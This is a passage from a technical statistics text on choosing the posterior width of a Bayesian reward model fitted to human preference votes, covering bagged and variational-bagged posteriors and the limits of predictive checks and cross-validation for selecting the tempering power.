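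A bagged posterior makes a similar correction without computing V or J. The modeller resamples M labels with replacement, computes the posterior, repeats this many times, and averages the posteriors. In large samples, the variance of the average is

(V⁻¹ + V⁻¹JV⁻¹) / M.

The first term is the usual posterior variance, and the second measures how much the posterior's centre moves between resamples. With M = n, their sum is at least as large as the sandwich variance. If the model is right, the two terms are equal and the standard deviation is 1.41 times too large. In the angle example with β_a = 4 and 400 labels, bagging raises the standard deviation from 3.1° to 7.6°, a little above the actual 6.9°.

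A larger M removes the excess width. *Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula M = n·v*/(v* − v), where v is the ordinary posterior variance and v* is the bagged variance at M = n. The example needs about 480 labels per resample, and a correct model needs 2n. Bagging can also narrow a posterior that is too wide. At β_a = 0.25, the formula gives about 1,900 labels per resample, and bagging with that M reduces the standard deviation from 12.6° to 6.6°. But M is a single number, so it can give the exact width for only one weight or one combination of weights.

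To save computation, Fan and colleagues replace each resampled posterior with a variational approximation that treats the weights as independent. This approximation normally discards the correlations between weights, but averaging over resamples recovers them from how the approximations' centres shift between resamples. In a two-dimensional example, about 30 resamples were enough to reproduce the shape of the exact posterior.

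They also trained neural networks for regression, assuming normal noise, on data with heavier tails. Nominal 95% prediction intervals covered 92.9–93.8% of the observations with the ordinary approximation and 94.6–95.7% with bagging. The gain is small but consistent across six settings, and it concerns predictions on the original data. The relevant result for a reward model is the large-sample theorem on the weights, which assumes independent observations and a fixed number of weights.

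### Why tuning on predictions doesn't settle the width

Choosing the power by checking predictions would take much less work. In *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, Zafar and Nicholls (2024) simulate new datasets from the tempered posterior and compare their log-likelihood with that of the real data. They choose the smallest power that a test at the 10% level doesn't reject. This rule improved predictions in their model of how word meanings change, but they call the work exploratory and say it is easy to construct cases where the rule fails.

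Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that the check fails for linear regression with normal noise, a standard case. If the noise variance is known and the prior is flat, the posterior has the same centre for every η, so the log-likelihood of the real data at that centre is also the same. The log-likelihood of a simulated dataset, at the coefficients that generated it, depends only on the simulated noise. The check therefore gives the same p-value for every η. If the variance is unknown and has the standard uninformative prior, the p-value varies with η but not with the data, so the data don't affect which η is chosen. In Le's simulations the rule chose the smallest η available, 0.1, and nominal 90% prediction intervals covered 97–99% of new observations.

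The proof doesn't hold exactly for votes, because the log-likelihood of simulated votes depends on how many pairs are close. But in the angle example, reward differences have the same distribution at every angle, so the p-value hardly changes with η. At β_a = 4, people are much less predictable than the model assumes, so the test rejects every power. At β_a = 0.25, it accepts every power and the rule returns the smallest, which widens a posterior that is already too wide. The test therefore detects the wrong rationality but can't be used to choose the power. Le adds that informative priors make the p-value depend on η, but mainly because the prior and the data then disagree.

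Predictive performance is also a weak test of width in large samples. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that for powers within any fixed positive range, the predictions converge to those of the single best-fitting parameter value, whether or not the model is right. Predictions average over the posterior, and once it is narrow, making it three times narrower or wider hardly changes that average. The power can matter in small samples, and the same paper reports datasets of 100 yes-or-no observations for which some powers gave noticeably better predictions.

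When predictions do respond to the width, they can point to the wrong value. Suppose the posterior is centred at θ* with a small variance v. Averaging over it changes the probability of a label by ½v times that probability's second derivative with respect to θ. Dividing by the probability and averaging over actual labels gives the change in the expected log-probability of a new label:

½v(J − V).

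If J exceeds V, widening the posterior always improves prediction at first, because the extra spread makes up for overconfidence in the likelihood. The best v for prediction then stays fixed as data accumulate. If J is below V, the best v is zero. If they are equal, this term vanishes and chance largely determines the best v.

*Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) reports simulations that fit this pattern. The simulations chose the power η by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others. When the regression left out a relevant input, making J exceed V, the chosen power fell roughly as 1/n, so the whole dataset kept the weight of a fixed number of observations. When the model was right, about half the runs chose an effectively infinite power, which reduces the posterior to a single point. The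 power chosen by SafeBayes settled near a constant in both cases.

For a linear reward model with a few dozen weights and thousands of varied comparisons, the theorem of McLatchie and colleagues should apply, and held-out accuracy will be nearly useless for choosing η. The theorem requires the posterior to concentrate, and they say that Bayesian neural networks never meet its assumptions. A reward model with more weights than labels doesn't meet them either, so tempering may change its predictions, as it did in the cold-posterior experiments. But the temperature that predicts best may still give the wrong width for the rewards.

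Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, conclude that calibrating predictions requires raising the probability of the new observation to a power, because a power on the posterior stops affecting predictions once the posterior is narrow. For a vote between two options, this is equivalent to changing the rationality coefficient β. A modeller can therefore use held-out votes to choose β for prediction, but the power that gives the posterior its correct width has to come from repeated estimates on independent or resampled data.
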